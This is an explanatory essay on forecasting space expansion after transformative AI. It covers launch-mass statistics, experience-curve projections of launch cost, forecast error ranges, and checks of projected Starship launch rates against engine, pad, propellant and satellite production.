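# What present space-industry trends imply about space expansion after transformative AI

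## What a forecast of space expansion after transformative AI has to estimate

Space industrialization is large-scale production, power generation or computing off Earth. Hardly any exists yet. Satellites carry signals and take pictures, but workers on the ground build nearly all the hardware, and solar panels in orbit power only the spacecraft they are attached to. People who study advanced AI now ask how quickly this might change, because many of them expect AI to speed up technology in general, including rockets and off-Earth factories.

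Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other, because the first concerns its effects and the second its abilities. For example, an AGI with no robots to control might design an excellent rocket but still need people to build it.

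*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the general argument for expecting AI to speed up technological progress. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If present trends last until AI research effort equals the human total, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. The paper lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges. The speedup would be large in mathematics and computer science but smaller in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics. Many experiments in rocketry are slow and expensive, so a tenfold average speedup in technology does not imply a tenfold speedup in space technology.

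### The industry at the end of 2026

Launch statistics mostly use low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface, as their reference destination. The basic measure of volume is mass to orbit, the tonnes of payload that rockets place in orbit, per year or in total. Payload means cargo and excludes the rocket's propellant, engines and structure.

SpaceX carries most of the mass launched to orbit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, puts its share at more than 80% of the world total in every year since 2023. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, on roughly 650 launches. An outside count, BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, gives a similar share. It lists 325 launches and 2,712 tonnes worldwide in 2025, of which SpaceX carried about 2,225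 tonnes, or 82%. The latest quarterly edition, BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026), lists 81 launches and 733 tonnes for April to June 2026, with SpaceX's share of the tonnage down to about two-thirds. In the four quarters to June 2026, there were 331 launches carrying about 2,800 tonnes, only 3% more tonnage than in 2025.

These figures are less certain than they look. BryceTech estimates a satellite's mass when the owner does not disclose it. *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), from the company-data site Kadoa, puts the mass launched worldwide in 2025 at 2,867 tonnes, about 6% more than BryceTech does. The number of launches also depends on definitions. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) cites a count from Jonathan's Space Report of 329 orbital attempts in 2025, including three near-orbital test flights. These discrepancies matter little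 to a forecast that spans factors of a thousand, but they do matter when interpreting a change of 3%.

Starship, the very large, fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released working satellites there (Boyle 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

Launch cost is what a launch costs the operator, and launch price is what a customer pays for it. Both are usually given per kilogram. The gap between them can be wide when one seller dominates, and writers often say "cost" for either. SpaceX cites NASA figures of $18,500 per kilogram as the historical average and $2,700 for the first Falcon 9, the company's main rocket. With Starship, it aims for at least 99% below the historical average, which would be $185 or less. Per-kilogram figures also depend on whether the total is divided by the mass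 carried or by the most the rocket can carry. SpaceX's 7,400 tonnes on 650 launches come to about 11 tonnes per flight, while a Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes if the company doesn't recover the booster. A customer who buys a whole rocket and uses half its capacity pays twice the full-load price per kilogram.

### Turning the question into quantities

How fast space activity is growing depends on the measure, even for the recent past. According to BryceTech, launches rose from 79 in April to June 2025 to 81 in the same months of 2026, but the number of spacecraft launched fell from 1,199 to 1,150 and tonnage fell by 2%. Over decades, the measures can diverge much more. Cheaper launches might increase tonnage while revenue stays flat, and factories on the Moon might add enormous industrial capacity while launches from Earth level off.

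A forecast has to name specific quantities if anyone is to check it later. Tonnes delivered per year to a stated orbit measure how much is transported. Dollars per kilogram, specified as either cost or price, measure how easy transport has become. Gigawatts in orbit measure what the hardware does there, at least for power generation and computing, the two uses that forecasters of large-scale space industry discuss most.

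The quantities constrain one another, so they can be used to check a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that orbital computing hardware weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, including solar panels and radiators. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then weigh 10,000 tonnes. All the world's rockets together would need about three and a half years to lift it at the rate of the year to June 2026. The launches would cost $27 billion at $2,700 per kilogram, or $1.85 billion at $185. Starship would need a hundred flights at its design payload of 100 tonnes. SpaceX's long-run ambition, which it ties to a presence on the Moon, is a terawatt of new computing capacity per year. On the same assumption, that is 10 million tonnes a year, about 3,600 times what the world launches now. A forecast that orbital computing will grow is consistent with both cases, so a useful forecast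 has to estimate how much.

A forecast given as a calendar year depends on both when the AI arrives and how long construction takes after that. Two people who both forecast 2045 may disagree about both. One might expect AGI in 2030 followed by fifteen years of slow construction, while the other expects AGI in 2043 followed by two years of fast construction. Counting years from a stated level of AI capability separates the two disagreements.

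A forecast also has to specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and whether they control any robots. "After AGI" leaves all three open, and each can change the forecast substantially. A usable forecast, of which there are few, would give something like the probability that annual mass to orbit passes a million tonnes within a certain number of years, given a hundred million AI workers as good as human engineers and factories able to build robots for them.

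### Epoch AI's proposal

The research organisation Epoch AI made that rarity its complaint in July 2026. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) takes as its example a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a fast-evolving civilization of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The prediction rests on two claims. One is that AI improves very quickly once AI does all the AI research, and Epoch AI finds this quite plausible. The other is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build almost anything within a couple of years, so that a shortage of talent is the main thing holding technology back. Whether that is true depends on how hard each technology is to develop, and on this side of the argument Epoch AI finds very little work. It proposes a procedure:

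1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. Fix the assumptions about AI. One option is AI that can replace any remote worker and needs the computing power of a single H100, a common AI chip. Another is to state the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control.
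3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Epoch AI argues that existing work comes close to such a forecast but falls short. Economists study how AGI would affect GDP, but world GDP could rise a hundredfold whether or not anyone reached the stars. Others point to organisms that multiply fast, which show little more than that physical doubling in days is possible. The closest work is exploratory engineering, which sets out a detailed and physically plausible route to a technology that nobody can build yet. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart, and concluded that humanity could within decades launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Such studies make no explicit assumption about AI. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that does,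 Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in a matter of weeks.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for the exercise to be informative. Epoch AI responds with historical examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before a rocket first crossed the 100 km line. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication through three satellites at fixed points above the equator about 19 years before it became reliable. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to make its point and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse.

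The record of exploratory engineering supports the resource estimate much better than the time estimate. Both men in the examples were right about what was possible, but neither calculation included a date. Epoch AI describes the task more as showing a plausible path given enough resources than as saying when the technology will exist. But its third step is to estimate how long development would take, and a forecast of how fast industry will spread into space needs that estimate.

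The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI replies by setting a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, based on a billion AIs that each match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If they could build a given technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. Had the analysis shown that the billion experts would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed by a route no expert would find. The result would then be useful only for identifying which capability the two sides disagree about.

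### Trends, physical bounds and past cases

Whatever procedure a forecaster follows, the numbers come from extending a trend, from physical limits, or from comparison with past projects.

Extending a trend means fitting a curve to past figures and projecting it forward. The curve may plot those figures against time or, as in the experience curves used for launch cost, against cumulative output. Kadoa's count of SpaceX's yearly tonnage shows how much the forecast depends on which years are used.

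| Year | SpaceX payload to orbit (tonnes) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | |
| 2020 | 308 | +155% |
| 2021 | 389 | +26% |
| 2022 | 680 | +75% |
| 2023 | 1,242 | +83% |
| 2024 | 1,763 | +42% |
| 2025 | 2,330 | +32% |
| 2026, to 14 November | 1,683 | about −17% at an annual rate |

Growth averaged 64% a year from 2019 to 2025. Continuing at that average would give about 3,800 tonnes for 2026, and continuing at the last year's rate would give about 3,100. The actual pace up to mid-November comes to about 1,900. The dip may well pass, since SpaceX plans to move its next generation of satellites to Starship. But most of the satellites behind this curve belong to Starlink, SpaceX's own broadband network, so the curve largely reflects one company's building programme. Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes persist, so it can't show the effect of a new cause such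 as transformative AI. Some forecasters therefore speed up the curve, or replace its growth rate with that of an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more robots, which increase production further. The result then depends mostly on the speedup or the new growth rate, neither of which comes from the launch data.

With physical bounds, the forecaster starts from laws that no technology can break and works out what they permit. Tsiolkovsky's equation is the classic case:

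Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with propellant, and m₁ is its mass after burning the propellant. Reaching low Earth orbit takes roughly 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. With exhaust at 3.5 km/s, a single-stage rocket must start about 15 times as heavy as it ends up. At 2 km/s the ratio is 110, which no builder could manage in one stage. The equation therefore rules out some designs even for a superintelligence.

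Calculating the energy needed to reach orbit is much less help in predicting when launch prices will fall, because the result is the same whether a tenfold drop takes five years or fifty. A kilogram in low orbit has about 34 megajoules more energy than a kilogram on the ground, or a little over 9 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs less than a dollar, compared with a launch price of $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9. No rocket will get near that energy cost, because a rocket also has to lift its own propellant, but energy alone clearly does not keep launch expensive.

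A forecaster can estimate dates from a reference class, a set of earlier projects that resemble the new one, by looking at how long they took and how far they overran. This accounts for unplanned delays, such as failed tests and lost funding. The method's weakness is that the result depends on which comparisons the forecaster chooses. Epoch AI warns of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its own favourite comparison. Someone who expects fast growth might cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, while a sceptic might cite Starship, which reached orbit only after a decade of development, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). Both facts are correct, but neither comes from an economy in which AI does the engineering. To use the Starship case, a forecaster has to estimate how much of that decade was spent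 on thinking, which AI might speed up, and how much on building hardware and waiting for the next test.

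## Projecting launch cost from past experience

Most numerical projections of launch cost extend an experience curve, also known as Wright's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found the pattern in solar panels, memory chips and dozens of other products. For rockets, forecasters usually count the total payload mass launched instead of the number of vehicles built. The formula is:

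C(x) = C₀ · (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x₀ is cumulative output at some starting date, C₀ is the unit cost at that date, x is a later cumulative output, and b sets how steep the curve is. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, equals 1 − 2^(−b).

Suppose a launch company has put 1,000 tonnes in orbit and now spends $4,000 per kilogram, with b = 0.322. Since 2^(−0.322) is 0.80, its learning rate is 20%. Its cost falls to $3,200 at 2,000 tonnes, $2,560 at 4,000 and $2,048 at 8,000. Reaching $400 takes 10.3 doublings, or about 1.3 million tonnes. The formula doesn't include time, so predicting when the cost will reach $400 requires a separate forecast of how much mass the company will launch each year. At a steady 1,000 tonnes a year, the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four.

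### Sixty-five years of launches

The largest dataset behind such a curve covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, on more than 330 rocket configurations. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, the economists Terzi and Nicoli (2026) estimated the cost of building one more copy of each rocket, including overheads but not research and development. They divided that cost by the rocket's maximum payload to low Earth orbit and converted everything to 2024 dollars. Where they had no figure for one version of a rocket, they used the figure for its closest relative.

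On this measure, the average cost of a kilogram fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Most of the early fall came during the race to the Moon, which brought the average down to roughly $20,000. It then stayed about level until the early 1990s, although cumulative payload kept rising. A single curve fitted to the whole period gives b = 0.34, a learning rate of 21.2%. Separate curves give learning rates of 17% for the Cold War and 44% for the years since. A statistical test finds a change of slope in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew.

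Very little of this decline comes from a given rocket getting cheaper with practice. Terzi and Nicoli find that within a family of related rockets, cost falls by only about 6% per doubling of that family's payload, or 8% since the Cold War. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average fell only because operators moved payload to cheaper rockets. Since then, costs within families have also fallen, but the switch to cheaper rockets has still contributed more to the decline.

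### How the projection reaches $273

Terzi and Nicoli project an average cost of about $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040 ($1,569 and $273 in the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*). The 21.2% learning rate can't produce these projections. At that rate, reaching $1,569 would take 3.8 doublings of cumulative payload, to about 14 times today's total, and reaching $273 would take 11.1 doublings, to about 2,200 times.

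The projected tonnages fall far short of that. In the central scenario, yearly payload grows by 13.3%, its average since 2010. According to the University of Cambridge, that takes it from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 to 9,100 in 2030 and 32,000 in 2040. The total launched after 2025 would reach about 36,000 tonnes by 2030 and 230,000 by 2040.

The difference arises because Terzi and Nicoli base their projection on the steeper curve fitted to the years since 2010 instead of the 21.2% curve. The two projected costs and the tonnages imply that the steeper curve has a learning rate of about 61% and that cumulative payload was near 39,000 tonnes at the end of 2025. That payload figure is believable, since it averages about nine tonnes per launch in the dataset. Together, the learning rate and payload figure also reproduce, to within a couple of percentage points, the paper's most cautious scenario, in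 which cost falls 45% by 2030 and 75% by 2040.

The table keeps the central scenario's tonnages and changes only the learning rate.

| Learning rate per doubling | Fitted to | Cost per kg in 2030 | Cost per kg in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Rockets within one family, since the Cold War | $3,600 | $3,100 |
| 21.2% | All launches, 1960–2025 | $3,100 | $2,000 |
| 44% | All launches since the Cold War | $2,200 | $770 |
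| about 61% | All launches since 2010 | $1,569 | $273 |

At the headline learning rate of 21.2%, the projected launch cost in 2040 is about $2,000, seven times the published figure of $273. To reach $273 at that rate, the world would have to launch an average of nearly 6 million tonnes a year until 2040, about 1,200 times the 2025 figure. Even reaching $1,569 by 2030 would take about 100,000 tonnes a year, starting now.

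The tonnages in the central scenario are plausible by comparison. Payload has grown by 31% a year since 2020, so the scenario's 13.3% is cautious, although the past year's 3% shows that growth can stall. The 61% figure is much harder to defend. Based on the paper's growth figures, cumulative payload has doubled only about one and a half times since 2010, and the projection extends the slope over almost three more doublings. The industry made one very large change in those fifteen years, the move to a rocket with a reusable booster. Extending the slope assumes that the progress from this change will continue at the same rate.

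Terzi and Nicoli test their method by fitting the curve to data up to 2015 and projecting to 2025. Every version predicts higher costs than actually followed, so they conclude that their new projections are, if anything, too cautious. But this is a single test, and it covers the decade in which SpaceX began reflying boosters routinely. A forecaster who ran the same test from 1970 would have found that costs stayed flat for twenty years.

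### What goes into the average

"Payload" in this curve means capacity. BryceTech's figure for mass delivered in 2025 is 2,712 tonnes, little more than half of the 4,900 tonnes of capacity, because many rockets fly partly empty or go to higher orbits. Dividing the same total launch cost by mass delivered raises the cost from $3,868 to about $7,000 per kilogram. The slope need not change as long as rockets fly about as full as before, but Starship could easily change that, since a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes is harder to fill.

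The history of launch cost looks very different when measured by the best rocket instead of the average one. By 1969 the heaviest rockets could place payload in orbit for $5,200 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021). The average at about that time was near $20,000. A curve of best rockets would therefore drop steeply in the 1960s and then hardly move for four decades, while the average could still fall somewhat as operators abandoned their most expensive vehicles.

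Launch costs have fallen more per doubling of launches than per doubling of tonnes launched. Using Terzi's end points, with roughly 10 launches at the start and 4,000 by 2024, the website Live in the Future calculates a drop of about 30% per doubling of launches. The drop per doubling of tonnage is smaller because rockets have grown, so tonnage has doubled more times than the number of launches. The two measures fit the past equally well but give different forecasts for Starship. Terzi and Nicoli note that 80 Starship flights could carry everything they project for 2030, which would be a large increase in tonnes but a sharp fall from the 325 launches of 2025.

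### Google's curve for SpaceX

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google (2025) applied the same law to SpaceX alone in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a study of computing in orbit. They plotted SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram against the total mass it had launched. The price fell from at least $30,000 on Falcon 1, SpaceX's small first rocket, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy, its largest before Starship, by which time SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. That is a learning rate of about 20%, or 18% to 24% depending on the starting point.

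Cutting the price ninefold, from $1,800 to $200, takes 9.8 doublings at 20% per doubling. Starting from 400 tonnes, that means launching about 370,000 tonnes more. The team converts this to 1,800 flights of a future Starship carrying 200 tonnes, or about 180 a year for ten years, and concludes that the price could reach $200 or less by around 2035. With 104,000 tonnes, the price would be about $300.

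This projection can already be checked against recent prices. SpaceX had launched 7,400 tonnes by March 2026, more than four doublings past the starting point, so the curve puts its price at about $700 per kilogram. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* reports that the list price of a Falcon 9 is $74 million, up from $70 million in 2025. Even with a full 23-tonne load, that is $3,200 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 as the current price elsewhere in their paper.

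The starting point matters so much because a young company can easily double the total mass it has launched. SpaceX could double its first 400 tonnes with a few dozen flights, but doubling 7,400 tonnes takes about three years at its present rate. Restarting the curve at 7,400 tonnes and $1,800 raises the tonnage needed to reach $200 from 370,000 to 6.8 million, and restarting it at $3,600 raises that to 59 million. The team acknowledges this sensitivity and says it is estimating what the economics could support, not what SpaceX will charge. Read that way, the study shows that $200 is conceivable but provides very little support for the 2035 date.

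The team also reaches the same price through an engineering estimate. It adds up the costs of parts, refurbishment and propellant for a planned version of Starship and gets about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, $60 if each component flies ten times, and $15 if each flies a hundred times. Even if SpaceX kept 75% of the price as margin, launches that cost it $60 per kilogram would sell for under $250 per kilogram. This estimate is more useful than the first because anyone can check its assumption about reuse as Starship flies.

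### Price can hide a fall in cost

SpaceX's costs could have kept falling with experience even as its list price rose, because its profit margin could have grown. If m is the share of the price that the seller keeps as margin, then price = cost / (1 − m). Suppose cost starts at $100 and falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles, while the margin rises from 20% to 60%. After three doublings, the cost has fallen to $51, but the price has risen from $125 to $128. A learning curve fitted to these prices would show no learning, even though costs had nearly halved.

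Falling prices can also make learning look faster than it is. If a competitor forces a seller's margin down from 75% to 50%, the price halves though the cost hasn't changed. A forecaster who attributes that drop to learning will project further declines that competition can't sustain, because a margin can shrink only so far.

Both are possible for SpaceX, which has little competition and no outside buyer for most of its launches. According to the newsletter Charting the Rubicon, which cites the prospectus, 122 of the 165 Falcon flights in 2025 were SpaceX's own missions, and customers' payloads made up 312 of the 2,213 tonnes launched. List prices therefore apply to about a seventh of the mass, and prices vary even within that share. The price for small satellites that share a rocket is about $7,000 per kilogram in 2026, according to New Space Economy, up from $5,500 before the increase described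 in Payload's *SpaceX Increases Rideshare Prices*. US military launches, which use various rockets and need extra services, have averaged about $201 million each in 2012 dollars, according to a 2025 presentation at a conference of the cost estimators' association ICEAA.

Terzi and Nicoli try to avoid the problem by estimating what rockets cost to build. That works best for rockets that fly once. For a reusable booster, the estimate also requires assumptions about how many flights share the building cost and how much refurbishment adds. New Space Economy points out that SpaceX's prospectus gives no simple cost per Falcon 9 launch. The often-quoted figure of $2,700 per kilogram is an old list price of $62 million divided by the rocket's maximum payload. Terzi and Nicoli rely on public online figures for modern rockets, so some of the costs in the most important part of their curve may actually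 be prices. If so, true costs have probably fallen faster than the curve shows.

### How wide the range should be

An experience curve gives a single line, and forecasters often report it as a single number. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how large the error around that number should be. They took 51 products and technologies, repeatedly fitted a curve to six years of data, and compared its forecasts with what happened up to twenty years later. The errors matched a formula, which for long series simplifies to:

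V ≈ σ² · (1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²) · (τ + τ² / (T − 1))

V is the variance of the forecast, measured on the natural logarithm of cost. σ is the typical size of the yearly changes that the curve doesn't explain, ρ measures how strongly one year's unexplained change carries over into the next (0.19 on average), τ is the number of years ahead, and T is the number of years of data. The term τ grows because each additional year brings new unexplained changes. The term τ² / (T − 1) grows faster because a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line extends.

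Launch was not among the 51 technologies, so applying the formula requires using σ from one that was. This estimate uses the value for solar panels, 0.145. With sixteen years of data (2010 to 2025) and a forecast fifteen years ahead, V is 0.86, and the 95% range runs from about a sixth of the central figure to six times it. For 2040, the central figure is $273 and the range is $44 to $1,700. For 2030, the range is $670 to $3,700, which barely excludes today's cost.

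Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats future launch tonnage as known and assumes a constant learning rate. The 21.2% curve gives a central figure of $2,000 for 2040 and, with the longer record, a range of about $480 to $8,300. The two ranges overlap between $480 and $1,700, but the data don't establish that the actual cost will fall there. A forecaster who can't choose between the slopes should cover both ranges, from tens of dollars to several thousand.

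Forecasters have been wrong by that much before. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* reports that in the early 1970s, after launch costs had fallen steeply for a decade, most experts expected them to reach $2,200 per kilogram within a few years, and that projections for the 1980s ran from $400 to $600, all in 2018 dollars. The average instead stayed around $18,500 until about 2010, so the projections for the 1980s were too low by a factor of 30 or more. Terzi himself thinks that space is at another turning point, and he says in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (Choi, 2026) that forecasting at such moments is very hard.

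### Does launching more make launching cheaper?

The curve shows that launch cost has fallen as cumulative payload has risen, but under steady growth a time trend fits just as well. If output grows by a fixed percentage each year and cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, then cost also falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, whether or not one causes the other. Lafond and colleagues find almost no difference between Wright's law and a time trend for solar panels, and only a slight advantage for Wright's law across all 51 technologies. For launch, cumulative payload accounts for 79% of the variation in cost in Terzi and Nicoli's full dataset, and the calendar year alone accounts for 74%.

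Whether launch cost falls with time or with experience hardly matters for a business-as-usual forecast, but it matters a great deal for one that includes transformative AI, because AI might break the steady growth that makes the two methods agree. If automated factories raised cumulative payload tenfold within a couple of years, a time trend would predict only a couple of years' worth of cost decline. If experience is the cause, cost would fall by 24% at the 8% learning rate, 55% at 21.2%, or 96% at 61%.

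Lower launch costs and higher launch volume probably cause each other. SpaceX could afford to launch thousands of Starlink satellites because it had a cheap rocket, and those satellites then supplied most of the payload on the curve. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) describes two routes to lower cost for Starship and its rival New Glenn, larger vehicles and reuse, and both are design decisions. Flight experience helps engineers make these decisions well, but a company has to spend years and billions of dollars before the first tonne flies. The best evidence that flying itself lowers cost is the 6% to 8% reduction within rocket families, which remains when Terzi and Nicoli control for changes that affected all rockets in a given year.

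Know-how from past launches can also be lost. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models an industry in which past launches make each rocket cheaper and more reliable, but the know-how gained can fade. A worldwide total that counts every Soviet launch of the 1970s overstates what today's engineers know, which is another reason to distrust a slope measured against it.

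### What AI could change in the formula

AI could lower launch costs in several ways. It could raise x faster by building and launching more rockets, so that each doubling comes sooner without changing the curve. It could raise b, so that engineers learn more from each flight. Or it could multiply the whole curve by a factor below one, for example by taking over labour that people now do.

Forecasters easily confuse a one-time saving with a permanently higher learning rate. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) assumes a 25% learning rate for industry in space instead of the more common 20%, partly because better robots should reduce the work of human operators. But if labour is half the cost of a launch and robots remove 90% of it, cost falls by 45% once, which is equivalent to about two and a half doublings at a 21.2% learning rate.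 A higher learning rate would lower cost further with every doubling. After ten doublings, cost is at 9% of its starting value with a learning rate of 21.2%, and at 0.6% with a learning rate of 40%. To justify the 40% rate, a forecaster must explain why AI would keep finding more to improve on every doubling. The launch record offers no example of this, because AI has not yet run a rocket programme.

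Launch costs have sometimes fallen in large single steps. The Google team's engineering estimate is that flying each Starship component a hundred times instead of once would cut the cost from $460 to $15 per kilogram, the same reduction as fourteen doublings at a 21.2% learning rate. AI engineers might reach that point years earlier than people would, but the saving can be made only once, and about $8 of the remaining $15 is propellant. It therefore makes more sense to forecast ordinary learning at 6% to 8% per doubling, and to estimate the cost and date of each new design separately, than to use one steep curve for both.

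## Checking the projection against factory output and launch rates

An experience curve takes future tonnage as given, but companies still have to build the rockets and satellites, fuel them and find places to launch them. A forecast in tonnes therefore implies particular levels of factory output and launch rates. Working these out takes simple arithmetic and can rule out a projection that looks reasonable on a cost chart.

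### From tonnes to engines

The number of flights a year is:

F = M / (P · f)

Here M is the forecast in tonnes a year, P is the most the rocket can carry, and f is the share of that capacity that operators actually use. The number of new engines a year is:

E = F · (e₁ / n₁ + e₂ / n₂)

The booster has e₁ engines and the upper stage has e₂. Each booster makes n₁ flights before its operator loses or retires it, and each upper stage makes n₂. For an expendable stage, n is 1.

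Falcon 9 is a good test case. SpaceX flew it 165 times in 2025, with nine Merlin engines on each booster and one on each upper stage. The company doesn't recover the upper stage, so to sustain that rate its factory has to build 165 of them a year, or about three a week. SpaceX has qualified its boosters for 40 flights each. If every booster lasted that long, 165 flights would wear out about four of them, and the rocket would need about 200 new Merlins a year, compared with 1,650 if boosters weren't reused. More than 80% of those 200 would go into upper stages.

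The engine formula covers only replacements. A company that wants to fly more often also has to build a bigger fleet, and its size depends on how quickly each vehicle can fly again. SpaceX reports a fleet of 24 boosters, so at the 2025 launch rate each booster flies about seven times a year, or once every 53 days.

### What 456 Starships a year would require

SpaceX has asked the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, to let it fly Starship up to 456 times a year from Starbase, its site in south Texas, up from the present limit of 25. At 100 tonnes each, 456 flights would carry 45,600 tonnes a year. That is six times the total mass SpaceX had launched by March 2026, and 16 times the mass the world launched in the year to June.

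Starship's booster has 33 Raptor engines and its upper stage has six. The number of engines SpaceX would have to build depends almost entirely on how many boosters and upper stages it recovers.

| Stages reused | Boosters built a year | Upper stages built a year | Raptors built a year | Raptors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 456 | 456 | 17,784 | 49 |
| Boosters, 10 flights each | 46 | 456 | 4,241 | 12 |
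| Boosters, 40 flights each | 11 | 456 | 3,112 | 9 |
| Both stages, 10 flights each | 46 | 46 | 1,778 | 5 |
| Both stages, 40 flights each | 11 | 11 | 445 | 1.2 |

Once boosters fly ten times, making them last longer helps little, because the upper stages alone use 2,736 engines a year. The big remaining saving is full reuse, with every stage recovered and reflown after little refurbishment. SpaceX's prospectus lists the catch and reuse of a booster among Starship's achievements, but for the upper stage it lists only a return to within three metres of the target. Until upper stages are reused, 456 flights a year would need 456 new ones, nearly three times as many as Falcon 9 uses, and each is far larger than Falcon 9's.

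In its busiest year so far, Starship flew five times, using at most 195 Raptors. SpaceX gives no output figure in its description of the Hawthorne factory, which makes both Merlins and Raptors, but its engine test site at McGregor, Texas, allows a rough check. The site has 15 test stands, some of them for Merlins. Even if all 15 tested only new Raptors, each stand would have to test more than three engines every day of the year in the no-reuse case. If each booster and upper stage flew 40 times, each stand would test one engine every 12 days.

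Even with full reuse, SpaceX would first have to build a fleet. If each Starship flew as often as a Falcon booster does now, 456 flights a year would require about 66 boosters and 66 upper stages, with nearly 2,600 engines in total. If each vehicle could fly weekly, nine boosters and nine upper stages would be enough. Fast turnaround therefore reduces the initial fleet more than long vehicle life does.

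The same arithmetic works for other rockets. Blue Origin's New Glenn has seven BE-4 engines on a reusable booster and two smaller engines on an upper stage that flies once, and it can lift about 45 tonnes. Carrying 45,600 tonnes would take more than 1,000 New Glenn flights. If each booster flew 25 times, the flights would use up fewer than 300 BE-4s but more than 2,000 upper-stage engines. A forecaster who checked only BE-4 output would miss the harder problem of making enough upper-stage engines.

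### Pads, workshops and propellant

SpaceX lists the ground requirements for frequent launches: more land, launch sites in several places, propellant plants, enough electric power and regulatory approval. Some of these can be quantified.

In 2025 Falcon 9 flew from three pads, an average of 55 launches each. At that rate, 456 launches a year would need nine pads. If Starship used only the two pads SpaceX describes at Starbase, each would have to handle 228 launches a year, about four times the Falcon 9 average, with a rocket several times as heavy. The towers would also have to catch as many as 912 returning stages a year. SpaceX plans to have four working Starship pads by the end of 2027.

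Stages may need inspection and repair between flights. SpaceX's Gigabay, a large assembly building under construction at Starbase, will have 24 work cells for assembly and refurbishment. If every stage went through a cell after every flight, each would have to leave in less than ten days. SpaceX hopes eventually to refly a Starship within an hour, in which case most stages would skip the building. If stages took 53 days between flights, as Falcon's do now, the cells could become the bottleneck, depending on how much of that time each stage spent in one.

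Propellant is less of an obstacle than its weight suggests. A Starship takes on roughly 5,000 tonnes, a little over a fifth of it methane and the rest liquid oxygen. 456 flights a year would use 2.3 million tonnes, including half a million tonnes of methane, which is less than 0.1% of US natural gas production. Making the oxygen, at about half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, would take around 100 megawatts of continuous power. Delivery is harder because one flight needs 250 truckloads at 20 tonnes each, which is why SpaceX wants to make propellant beside the pads.

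Some flights will also carry propellant as their cargo. SpaceX plans to refuel Starships in orbit before they leave for the Moon or Mars, and every tanker flight counts towards the launch total without delivering satellites or machinery. A forecast of industrial tonnage should leave those flights out.

### Who builds the cargo?

The same check applies to the satellite factory. SpaceX built about 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond, Washington, from December 2025 to April 2026. It launched about 3,100 in 2025, and its own payloads that year weighed about 1,900 tonnes, so a satellite weighs roughly 0.6 tonnes. A full year at 70 a week would produce about 2,200 tonnes of satellites, enough to fill 22 Starships. Filling 456 Starships would take about 20 times as much.

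Larger satellites would reduce the number needed. SpaceX expects a Starship to carry up to 60 of its next model, V3, so 456 flights could launch about 27,000 a year, or more than 500 a week. SpaceX estimates that its satellites have useful lives of three to five years, so launching 27,000 a year would eventually sustain a network of 80,000 to 140,000, compared with 11,100 at the end of September 2026. Broadband alone is unlikely to need that many, so a forecast of 45,600 tonnes a year depends on some other cargo. SpaceX proposes launching computing satellites with about 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. At that ratio, 456 full Starships a year would carry 4.6 gigawatts of computing power.

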